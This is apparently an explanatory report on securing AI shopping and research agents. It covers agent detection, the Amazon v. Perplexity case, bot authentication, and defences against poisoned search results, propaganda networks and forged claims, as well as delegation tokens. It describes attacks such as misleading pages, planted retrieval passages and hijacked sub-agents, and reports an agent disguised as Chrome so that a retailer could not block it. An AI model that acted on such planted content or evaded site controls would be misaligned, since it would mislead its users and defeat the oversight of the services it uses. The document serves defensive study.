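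The remaining signal is how a visitor clicks and types. The puzzle tests by Song and colleagues suggest that in 2026 even a strong agent did not move like a person. It is doubtful that this difference will last, since developers could presumably train agents on recordings of human movement. The benchmark also does not show how many people a real shop would turn away with such a check.

That second kind of error matters a great deal when agents are a small share of visitors. Suppose the rail site gets 100,000 visits, 2,000 of them from agents. Its detector recognises 95% of the agents and mistakes 1% of the people for agents:

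- agents flagged: 0.95 × 2,000 = 1,900
- people flagged: 0.01 × 98,000 = 980

About a third of the flagged visitors, 980 of 2,880, are people trying to buy a ticket. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 98.9% accuracy, because the detector classified 98,920 of the 100,000 visits correctly. A program that flagged nobody would score 98%. A single accuracy figure from a vendor is therefore little use without both error rates and the share of agents in the test. Who chose the agents also matters, because a detector that recognises openly automated browsers may miss an agent whose operator is trying to avoid detection.

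### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent's operator may have a commercial reason to keep it unrecognisable. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, recognising the agent would have allowed Amazon to block it. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to the appeals court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon therefore receives the Assistant's requests from the customer's computer.

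According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products on its store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and that Perplexity later resumed it with the agent disguised as ordinary Chrome.

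Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against computer hacking, and its Californian counterpart. It argued that Comet broke Amazon's terms of service, worsened the shopping experience and created privacy risks, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools and keep showing people advertisements, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Perplexity also said that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

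Both sides have a point. A customer who can ask a friend to order something for her may reasonably wonder why she can't ask a program. Amazon has to deal with mistaken orders and stolen accounts, and it can hardly investigate an agent's mistakes if its records show only the customer. Those problems are real, but Amazon's interest in advertising makes its judgement of which agents are unsafe less trustworthy.

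The courts disagreed about whose permission counts. On 9 March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the account holders' permission did not matter. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon suspended the ban while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

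On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, so Perplexity itself probably did not break either law. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). In the latest ruling, on 10 September, it left that decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

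Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar, which seems too strong for a preliminary decision about two computer-access laws. The decision does not require a shop to serve agents, and a shop that can recognise one may still try to block it. The court also relied on the Assistant's need for the user's direction. An agent that runs on a provider's server and sends its own requests might be a harder case, because the provider's machines would be connecting to the shop.

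Web Bot Auth could have removed one honest reason for disguising an agent as Chrome. Meunier and Major note that an agent may need to present itself as Chromium, the software Chrome is built on, so that pages display properly. With a separate signature, it can do so and still identify its provider. But Perplexity had little to gain from signing as long as Amazon intended to use the signature to block it.

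### The gatekeeper objection

If signing becomes common, a few companies may end up deciding which agents can use the web. Engineers raised this worry at the working group's November 2025 meeting (minutes in IETF, 2025). Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks which prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. A shop that could recognise the bot could show it a better price or block it. Gillmor also predicted that, if sites and evasive bots continued their contest despite signing, signing would mainly give well-resourced providers a fast lane.

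Mark Nottingham, who had helped to start the effort, acknowledged a risk of centralisation, because a bot builds its reputation over time and a newcomer has none. Alissa Cooper questioned whether a bot's identity was a good substitute for its behaviour. The chairs dropped the planned discussion of detailed proposals, and one of them, David Schinazi, conceded that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

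The charter had already become somewhat weaker on this point. An early version, *DRAFT Charter*, ruled out new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser clients. Under the approved text, the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the web's openness.

Defenders of the protocol can reply that Meunier and Major let each operator decide whether to sign, and state that the absence of a signature gives a site no grounds for treating a request differently. Their design also has no central registrar. Anyone with a domain can publish a directory, and any site can check signatures itself. This may be an improvement for small operators, since the older way to be recognisable was to buy a dedicated block of IP addresses, which is expensive and requires specialist knowledge.

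The reply is right about the protocol but does not address the worry about how it will be used. Meunier and Major also let each site decide how to treat unsigned requests. A small rail company is unlikely to judge hundreds of providers for itself, so it will probably accept its content-delivery network's list. If a network in front of many sites starts blocking or slowing unsigned bots by default, signing is optional only for operators who can do without those sites. The objection is about a possible future, though, and Google's advice to keep using the older checks suggests that refusing all unsigned agents would be impractical for now.

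Rescorla, who argued at the November meeting that anonymous browsing was worth protecting, has since proposed a scheme with Barnes in which the site never learns which operator is contacting it. An organisation called an anchor checks that an operator meets the anchor's policy, such as being a registered company, and signs an endorsement. The operator then gives the site a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The proof includes a value that is fixed for a given endorsement, site and period, so the operator cannot use the endorsement twice to double its allowance. In return, the site issues an anonymous credential valid for a limited number of requests.

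The rail company could then limit how many requests each operator makes without being able to single out Consumer Reports. But it could not block the one operator whose agents reserve and abandon seats, or compile a record of what that operator did. If registering with an anchor is cheap, an operator can also multiply its allowance by collecting several endorsements. Rescorla and Barnes describe their draft as early and lacking significant security analysis. According to the IETF agenda (2026), the working group allotted it 40 minutes in July 2026, the same as signed requests.

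The anchors could also become gatekeepers. Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large content-delivery network might act as its own anchor. It could then refuse to endorse an operator at all, though it could not use the scheme to block that operator from only one customer's site unless it ran the credential checks for that site separately.

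## From late 2025: checking whether a source is reliable and its claims true

A web page can cost Ana money even if it contains no instructions for her agent. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two messages from a ticket seller. The first offers tickets for £100 and tells the agent to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The second offers the same tickets and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter for injected instructions may catch the first message, but the second contains only information and is harmful only if the seller is lying about the refund.

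Schlichtkrull uses the term "attack by content" for misleading an agent with false, slanted or incomplete information. Some of these attacks already target only software. When graphics cards were scarce in 2025, people posted fake eBay listings that warned humans not to buy, leaving only bots to do so.

An agent can't refuse all persuasion, because tasks such as finding a cheap ticket require it to act on what other people write. It can also learn little about a message's honesty from the wording, since people who judge honesty from surface cues do no better than chance, and language models can imitate a trustworthy style. The agent therefore needs evidence from outside the message. Professional fact-checkers also look for such evidence, so Schlichtkrull proposes that developers adapt existing research on automated fact-checking.

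### The steps of a fact-check

If Ana's agent reads that the line is closed from 16:00, a fact-check would go through five steps, each of which can fail:

1. The agent decides whether the claim is worth checking. A full check costs time and money, so it should concentrate on claims that would do harm if they were false. A cheap first screen may rely on the wording or on the model's own confidence, and a well-written lie can pass both.
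2. It searches for evidence. Earlier fact-checks are very useful because false claims tend to repeat, but none will exist for a closure announced an hour ago. An attacker can also plant pages where the agent is likely to look.
3. It examines the sources. Programs that rate news outlets have often judged how an outlet writes, which a forger can copy, instead of looking for outside evidence about its record.
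4. It decides whether to believe the claim. It needs a rule for when it finds no evidence, and another for when the evidence conflicts.
5. It explains the decision to Ana. Users tend to rely on an AI system too much, and an explanation helps only if it is easy to understand.

The best fact-checking systems that Schlichtkrull cites correctly verify 60–65% of real-world claims. He still advises caution before letting an agent make payments.

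He also tested 19 models on 60 invented attacks involving charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. In each case, an agent doing research for a user had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary. On average, the models passed on 88.6% of the documents, and 99.5% of those about charities. Schlichtkrull then gave them a sentence refuting the document, a critical note on its source, or both. These are the shares of misleading documents that four of the models passed on:

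| Model | No help | Refutation | Note on the source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The note on the source helped all 19 models more than the refutation did. But Schlichtkrull wrote both himself, so the agents did not have to find either. And all 60 documents were attacks, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

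### One false page at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) made agents find the evidence themselves. They had GPT-5 write four imaginary worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and asked 587 questions about invented things such as the court case Chen v. TaskForge. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, because a remembered answer isn't evidence of how an agent treats its sources.

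Each search returned ten results, and an agent could use its tools for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search. It contained detailed but invented figures, studies or quotations. Several truthful articles supported the correct answer, and the agent could reach all of them. Four of the six models gave these shares of correct answers:

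| Model | Without the false article | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost entirely in both conditions.

GPT-5 lost nearly three quarters of its correct answers. It averaged 6.61 tool calls, barely more than the 6.45 it made before. The models still reported high confidence when they were wrong. Many failed runs ended after one or two calls. Longer searches did not always help, because the models also had trouble combining what they found. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

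People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from one world, but the results show that the questions were answerable. A careful reader could notice that no other article mentioned the invented study.

Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, and they suspect that the models took it as a sign of reliability. They gave all six models the same plain prompt, and the models were all from OpenAI and are now old. A newer agent that has to find a second source before answering might do much better, but access to the truth was not enough to protect these agents.

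On the real web, an attacker first has to get a page to the top of the search results, for instance through paid placement or by tailoring it to the search engine. How hard this is depends on the search engine. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) reports 19% exposure to hostile pages with BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words. It also found that rankers built on language models resisted these pages better but needed much more computing power.

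### The Pravda audits

Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it produces no original content and republishes state media, officials and influencers through "seemingly independent websites". Counts of its sites range from about 150 to over 190. It apparently aims to reach language models more than human readers, through the models' training data or the search engines that chatbots use. Researchers call this LLM grooming.

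Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, audited ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda* reports that the chatbots identified the material as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

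A second audit, in April 2025, found a much smaller effect. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and about two thirds of these came from Gemini. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), almost all of them from Copilot, but only four used the site to support the claim. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports".

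Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The breakdown in The Decoder separates these two kinds of answer, but nobody outside NewsGuard can check how it sorted them without the scoring rules.

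The second audit's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and most of the chatbots rarely changed their answer when asked again, so replacing a few questions could have changed the 5% considerably. Both audits also asked about known false claims, so neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

The researchers also disagree about the cause. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, five closely matched very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned false claims that major media had widely debunked. The citations of Pravda came from the first two groups. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute these citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and see little evidence of successful grooming.

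The two explanations are compatible, because an operator can fill a void with its own pages. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may also create a void on purpose. Ana's agent is likely to encounter a void, since few people write about a closure on a particular railway line this afternoon. A bus company would not need millions of articles to dominate those search results.

Copies can also reach better-known sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites. An agent could therefore find the same claim on a Pravda site and on Wikipedia and count them as two sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded such a network from its training data, but developers can do this only after somebody has exposed the network.

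### What agreement between sources is worth

The value of agreement depends on how the sources came to agree. Assume that the agent initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the line is closed, or odds of 1 to 4. It then reads a report of the closure on a travel site. Such sites report a closure 80% of the time if the line is closed and 20% of the time if it is open, so the report is four times as likely if the line is closed. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that factor:

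odds after = odds before × P(report | closed) / P(report | open).

If three sites report the closure and each found out separately, the factor applies three times:

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16.

The odds are now 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If the second and third sites copied the first, they would carry the report whether or not it was true, so each of them contributes a factor of 1:

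1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1.

The odds are then 1 to 1, or 50%. The agent sees the same three reports in both cases.

Even a slight suspicion of copying makes a large difference. If *c* is the probability that the second and third sites copied the first, the combined factor is

(*c* × 0.8 + (1 − *c*) × 0.8³) / (*c* × 0.2 + (1 − *c*) × 0.2³).

With *c* at 10%, the probability of a closure falls from 94% to 83%, and with *c* at 50% it falls to 61%. If the line is open, three matching reports of a closure are probably copies, because copies always repeat the original's mistake and three separate sites seldom make the same one.

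Deliberate lies are worse than copies. If a bus company owns all three sites and would report a closure whether or not there was one, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 20%, no matter how many sites the company adds.

The agent therefore has to count independent origins. It cannot do that by counting domain names, certificates or keys, because in a Sybil attack one owner holds many of them, so it has to tell the owners apart. Even different owners are not always independent, since three honest newspapers may all print the same agency report.

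### Answering from each passage separately

Software usually gives a model all the passages it has retrieved at once, so a single planted passage can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers separately from each passage or small group of passages, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group. The software then combines the answers.

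The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. If the software retrieves *k* passages and an attacker plants *k′* of them, the planted passages push out the *k′* lowest-ranked honest ones. The attacker cannot change the result if, among the *k* − *k′* honest passages that remain,

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > *k′*.

If one of ten passages is planted, the other nine are genuine. If six of those lead to "open", two to "closed" and one to "don't know", "open" leads by four votes. The planted passage can add only one vote to "closed", whatever it contains and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

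Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords, counts each one at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model writes its final answer from these keywords, without the passages. For longer texts, another version has the model predict the next word from each passage separately and adds up the probabilities. Since no probability exceeds 1, each passage has limited influence.

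Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about current events, and the ordinary method answered 69%. Xiang and colleagues could prove for 38% of the questions that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct under attack. In their tests with actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

The proof requires the useful honest passages to outnumber the malicious ones, and the researchers mainly considered one planted passage among ten. PoisonedRAG planted five texts for a retriever that returned five, which would leave almost no honest ones to count. Later tests have also planted few texts. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with a proof, poisons one of eight retrieved texts (20%, rounded down).

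*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for the largest group of documents that agree. The model again answers from each document separately. A second model estimates how likely each pair of answers is to be contradictory, and the software marks a pair as contradictory if the probability is at least 50%. The software then selects the largest set of documents without any contradictory pair. If two sets are the same size, it takes the one with higher-ranked documents, so it would choose documents 1, 2 and 3 over documents 1, 2 and 5. The first model writes the final answer from the selected set.

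Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are malicious and the comparison model makes few errors. With a perfect comparison model, the method works as long as fewer than half are malicious. With ten documents, two of them malicious, the comparison model must misclassify less than about 6% of pairs of honest answers as contradictory, and the limit gets stricter with more documents. The researchers' model classified about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test and about 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These tests don't measure the same error rates as the proof, but the results leave doubt about whether its conditions hold in practice.

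The two teams disagree about whether to use search rank as evidence. Shen and colleagues use it because search engines have spent over two decades making high positions hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues reject both rank and timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. The false article at the top of the results in Shah and Ozgur's experiment shows the danger of trusting rank if Xiang and colleagues are right.

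Both defences also count documents, and one owner can supply many of them. Giving each owner a single vote would make it easier to justify assuming that most votes are honest, but the software would first have to know who owns each site.

### What each source has the authority to state

Some false claims can be recognized because they appear in the wrong place. PIPES, the system that Kariyappa and colleagues developed at Nvidia, screens each tool result before the agent reads it. In their example, a user wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform rates Honest Bowl 4.5 and Attacker Noodles 3.9, but the owner of Attacker Noodles writes in the menu tags field that its rating is now 4.9. An agent that believes the owner's claim will order from Attacker Noodles instead of Honest Bowl.

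PIPES applies two checks to each part of a result:

- Prior consistency: the part should contain the kind of information that belongs there. Menu tags describe food, so a rating is out of place.
- Provenance hierarchy: a less trusted source may not contradict or override a more trusted one. A restaurant's owner therefore cannot replace the platform's rating.

For tools with fixed fields, developers can specify in advance what each field should contain and who controls it. Kariyappa and colleagues expect tool makers to publish these specifications, but for their tests they wrote the specifications themselves from the tools' documentation and samples of normal data. Numbers and other values with a fixed format serve as trusted reference points.

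Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so PIPES uses the agent's earlier steps to work out what to expect. If the agent opened an inbox to get a login code from GitHub, the relevant email should contain a code and come from GitHub. Ordinary program code first divides the inbox or page into parts with one source each and attaches any available evidence of origin, such as an authenticated sender. A language model then applies the two checks. In the experiments, the software removed every part that failed either check.

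The researchers tested PIPES on 195 attack cases with an attacking model that could revise its text up to ten times. After each failure, this model received the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdicts. Attacks on an agent running on Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 84.7% of cases without a defence and 2.3% with PIPES, averaged over six groups of tasks. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate fell from 21.6% to 1.1%. PIPES did not make either agent less useful on average when nobody attacked. With PIPES, attacks on the Gemma agent succeeded most often in travel booking, at 7.1%, but that was only two of 28 cases. A guard that reviewed actions left the rate there at 50%.

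Because PIPES relies on a language model, it can miss violations or remove harmless text. The attacks also changed only one part of one result, so the tests did not include an attacker who controls several sources. Kariyappa and colleagues state that PIPES does not check whether claims are true. PIPES should remove a visitor's comment that the fare has risen to 79 euros, because visitors do not set fares, but it would let through a wrong fare in the rail company's own field.

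### What a signed photograph proves

The agent might also find a photograph of a barrier across the track. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the media standard C2PA as a way to bind a file's origin and editing history to it.

It does this with a signed record called a manifest. The camera or editing program lists statements about the file, such as when it created the image and what it changed, then adds a hash of the image and signs the record. A program that edits the image later can add its own manifest, which refers to the earlier one. The agent can check these records as it would any other signed message.

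A valid manifest shows that the signer made those statements about exactly this image. The statements may still be false, and the caption may be false even if the image's origin is recorded correctly. Someone could put up a barrier just for the photograph, or use a signing camera to photograph a forged picture on a screen. A missing manifest is weak evidence against an image, because copying or converting a file can remove the manifest.

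Physical traces can provide evidence that does not depend on trusting the signer. Hatami and colleagues describe how recordings can pick up small changes in the frequency of the electricity supply, which can help confirm when and where someone made the recording. The method needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so it does not work for a single photograph.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar signed history for web text, which would record where a text came from, what it derives from and how closely a person supervised it. If honest sites adopted this, an agent could see that three articles derive from one agency report and count them as one source. A network such as Pravda, however, would have a strong incentive to omit the history.

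### New facts and small sources

Most of these methods favour claims that many sources or established sources already report, which is a problem when something has just changed. Suppose a tree falls on the line at 15:20 and a passenger mentions it on her blog five minutes later. Nine other pages still show the normal timetable. RobustRAG would favour the nine pages because they outnumber the blog, and ReliabilityRAG would leave the blog out because it contradicts them. PIPES might remove it for contradicting the rail company. Ana's agent would buy a ticket for a train that will not run, even though every check worked as intended.

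Schlichtkrull found that agents were most vulnerable to fake charities. Part of the difficulty here too is the shortage of early evidence, since people give most in the days right after a disaster, before reliable information about new charities is available. An agent that donates without waiting for confirmation may pay a fraudster, but if it waits, it may miss the time when a donation helps most.

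Reliability ratings can also entrench sources that already have a good reputation. Shen and colleagues suggest citation counts and PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it, as possible measures of reliability. A new site has few links or citations, however accurate it is. Ratings can also reproduce existing prejudices. Schlichtkrull cites research in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than claims from female ones, and he warns that systems trained on such judgements could exclude marginalised people.

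Dropping the ratings would not solve this. If every site counted equally, an attacker with ten domains could outvote the rail company. A majority vote is also no more likely than a ranking to accept the first accurate report.

A more promising approach is to rate sources on particular claims instead of overall. The rail company is the best source on whether it has cancelled a train, and its status page will probably change before most travel sites do. A passenger group may know just as much about whether the company's trains usually run late, and has less reason to hide it. The blog, even if the agent does not trust it, gives the agent a reason to check the status page again before paying.

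The agent can also leave the question open. Shah and Ozgur recommend evaluations that reward a model for declining to answer when its uncertainty is justified. If the status page does not load and the ticket is non-refundable, the agent can tell Ana that one blog reports a fallen tree and let her decide. This is less convenient for her, but she still has until 18:00.

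## 2026: delegation, chains of agents and the identity of tools

Once Ana tells her agent to go ahead, the rail company has to check whether she allowed this particular purchase. A Web Bot Auth signature identifies only the provider, and an ordinary OAuth token often permits more than she meant to allow. This check is harder if the agent passes part of the errand to another agent or uses a tool that a third company runs. Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 therefore went into giving each running agent its own credential and recording who had delegated what to it.

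### Whose name is in the log

Many agents avoid the problem by logging in as the person they work for. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a log may then show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee opened it, an agent did so on her behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. Similarly, ten agents that share an API key all appear in the log under one name.

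The organisation loses non-repudiation, the ability to hold a party to an action it later denies. NIST points out that this can happen even if nobody shares a password. An agent that runs on Ana's computer under her user account can open whatever she can open, and its commands look like hers.

Such logs also help attackers. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a guide to agents that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026. In one of the guide's scenarios, an attacker tricks an agent that has too many permissions into acting under a trusted identity, and the resulting logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

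The survey figures are discouraging, but many come from companies with something to sell. Kiteworks, a security vendor, reports that 63% of organisations cannot limit an agent to its purpose, 60% cannot quickly stop one that misbehaves and 55% cannot isolate AI systems from the wider network. Zuplo, also a vendor, warns readers to weigh these as vendor figures. A 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS found that 76% of organisations had seen sharp growth in non-human identities, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman*. That category also includes ordinary programs, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from agents. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for companies in general without knowing how many organisations were surveyed and what kind they were.

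In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the company KloudStax gives a simple rule for assigning identities. An agent that does a job for a business, such as sorting every customer's support requests, should act under its own name alone. An agent that does a task for one person should also have its own name, but each request should carry the person's name as well. It may then do only what both are allowed to do:

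permitted actions = *P*(Ana) ∩ *P*(agent).

Suppose Ana may search for fares, buy tickets and cancel her season ticket, while the agent may search, buy and request refunds. When the agent acts for Ana, it may only search and buy, because those are the only actions both are allowed to take. The log shows both names.

### A credential for each running program

Before the rail company can log the agent's name, the agent needs a way to prove it. Giving it a password only moves the problem, because something has to store the password and decide which program may read it. SPIFFE avoids this starting secret. It names each program with an address such as `spiffe://provider.example/travel/17`, and SPIRE, the software that implements the standard, issues the credential as follows:

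1. The SPIRE server checks evidence about the machine, for instance a signed statement from the cloud company that operates it.
2. The agent's process starts and asks a helper program on the same machine for a credential.
3. The helper asks the operating system what is making the request, including which account it runs under and which software image it started from.
4. SPIRE compares the answers with entries that the provider registered in advance.
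5. If they match, the process receives a credential for the registered name. It typically lasts an hour or less, and the helper renews it.

The credential can be a certificate or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed block of named values. A JWT is easier to send through web software, but it is normally a bearer token.

How finely these names distinguish agents depends on how the provider registers them. If 600 travel instances run from the same image under the same account, a simple entry gives them all the same name. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, addressed a similar problem in a preview released late in 2026. Its customers assign permissions through roles, and many agents may run under one role. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, the preview gives each workload its own identity, using attestation from the service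 that runs it. Customers can use that identity in their access rules and find it in AWS's activity log. Agents can also present it to outside services as a SPIFFE certificate or JWT.

A provider that found one of its 600 travel instances abandoning seats could then stop that instance and leave the other 599 running. But conversations within one process would still share an identity. An agent that obeyed the comment under the fare would also keep its valid credential. The preview covered only AWS's Kubernetes service, which runs software in containers, and Bedrock AgentCore, its service for agents.

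AWS announced a second preview, the IAM Credential Broker, on 29 November. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* explains that the broker stores the long-lived credentials for outside services and gives the agent only short-lived tokens for services that use OAuth. The user approves access once, and the broker renews the tokens in the background. An agent acting for a user gets only that user's permissions.

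This protects the stored credentials from an agent that leaks whatever it can see. But a hijacked agent can still ask the broker for another token, which is the weakness Thakker sees in such designs. A broker that attaches credentials to any request is a confused deputy. He proposes that the broker check each agent's identity, grant as little access as possible and send requests only to approved destinations.

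### Ana's grant and the sub-agent's share of it

A workload credential proves which program is running, but the rail company still needs evidence that Ana sent it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South, Alan Chan and others, proposes three separate signed statements. The first is an ordinary login token that identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and describes its properties. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and specifies what the user allows the agent to do and for how long.

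Keeping them separate lets Ana withdraw her permission without affecting the agent's identity, and lets the provider replace the agent without changing hers. Software cannot reliably enforce limits that people express in ordinary language, so South and colleagues also suggest that a model translate them into formal permissions that a person can inspect. If the model turned "a ticket for at most 80 euros" into "tickets for at most 80 euros each", Ana would have to notice the mistake before she approved it.

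Their design extends OAuth, which also has a standard for passing authority on. RFC 8693, which the IETF published in 2020, describes token exchange: a program hands in one token and receives another that suits a different recipient or task. Suppose that on 1 October 2026 the rail company's authorization server has issued the following token for Ana's travel agent. (It shows the limits in the style of Rich Authorization Requests and leaves out the signature.)

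```
{
  "iss": "https://login.rail.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://rail.example",
  "exp": 1790877600,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "rail_ticket",
    "actions": ["search", "buy"],
    "max_total_eur": 80
  }],
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-17" }
}
```

`iss` identifies the server that issued the token, `sub` the person whose authority it carries, and `aud` the service it is meant for. `exp` gives the token's expiry time, 18:00 UTC, in seconds. The actor claim, `act`, identifies the agent using Ana's authority.

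The travel agent now wants a sub-agent, the fare finder, to compare trains. It sends its own token to the authorization server, along with a credential that identifies the fare finder, and asks for a token that allows only searching. The server checks both and issues this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.rail.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://rail.example/fares",
  "exp": 1790867400,
  "authorization_details": [{
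    "type": "rail_ticket",
    "actions": ["search"]
  }],
  "act": {
    "sub": "fare-finder-4",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-17" }
  }
}
```

The fare finder can search until 15:10 but cannot buy anything. It never holds the first token, so a page that hijacks it cannot make it spend Ana's money directly. The page could still make it return a false fare to the travel agent, which is allowed to buy.

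To make sure that authority only shrinks, the server can compare each new grant with the old one. If a grant allows a set of actions *A*, a maximum payment *m* and an expiry time *e*, a grant derived from it must satisfy

*A′* ⊆ *A*, *m′* ≤ *m* and *e′* ≤ *e*.

The fare finder's grant passes, since {search} ⊆ {search, buy}, 0 ≤ 80 and 15:10 is before 18:00. If every exchange follows the rule, no agent further down the chain can have more authority than Ana gave the first one. But RFC 8693 leaves the rule to the server's policy, so a badly configured server could issue a broader token.

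The rule also applies to each token separately. If the travel agent obtained tokens for three buyers, each with a limit of 80 euros, all three tokens would pass and the buyers could spend 240 euros in total. To enforce Ana's limit, the rail company has to keep a running total for her grant or accept only one purchase under it.

Token exchange can also recreate the borrowed account, because the standard allows impersonation. The new token then identifies only Ana, and the rail company cannot tell that an agent is involved. An organisation that wants both the user's and the agent's names in the log has to require the actor claim.

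### What a chain of actors leaves undecided

Under RFC 8693, the rail company may decide what to allow based only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, here the fare finder. The nested claims about earlier actors are for information only and must not affect that decision.

One reason to leave earlier actors out of the decision is that the fare finder could otherwise use the travel agent's authority. If it tried to buy a ticket, the site might find `travel-agent-17` in the token and allow the purchase because that agent may buy. But this also means the rail company cannot rely on the nested name to refuse service. If it discovers that a stranger has hijacked the travel agent, it has to cancel the tokens derived from that agent's grant or wait for them to expire. A service that checks only signatures and expiry times may not detect a cancellation, which is a good reason to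 give the fare finder a token that lasts ten minutes instead of three hours.

The chain also records which agent passed authority to which, but not the request itself. A travel agent that acts on a false closure notice may send the fare finder to look for buses, and the chain will still list the names in the correct order. In this example, the authorization server writes the whole chain and the agents do not sign their own links, so the record is only as reliable as the server.

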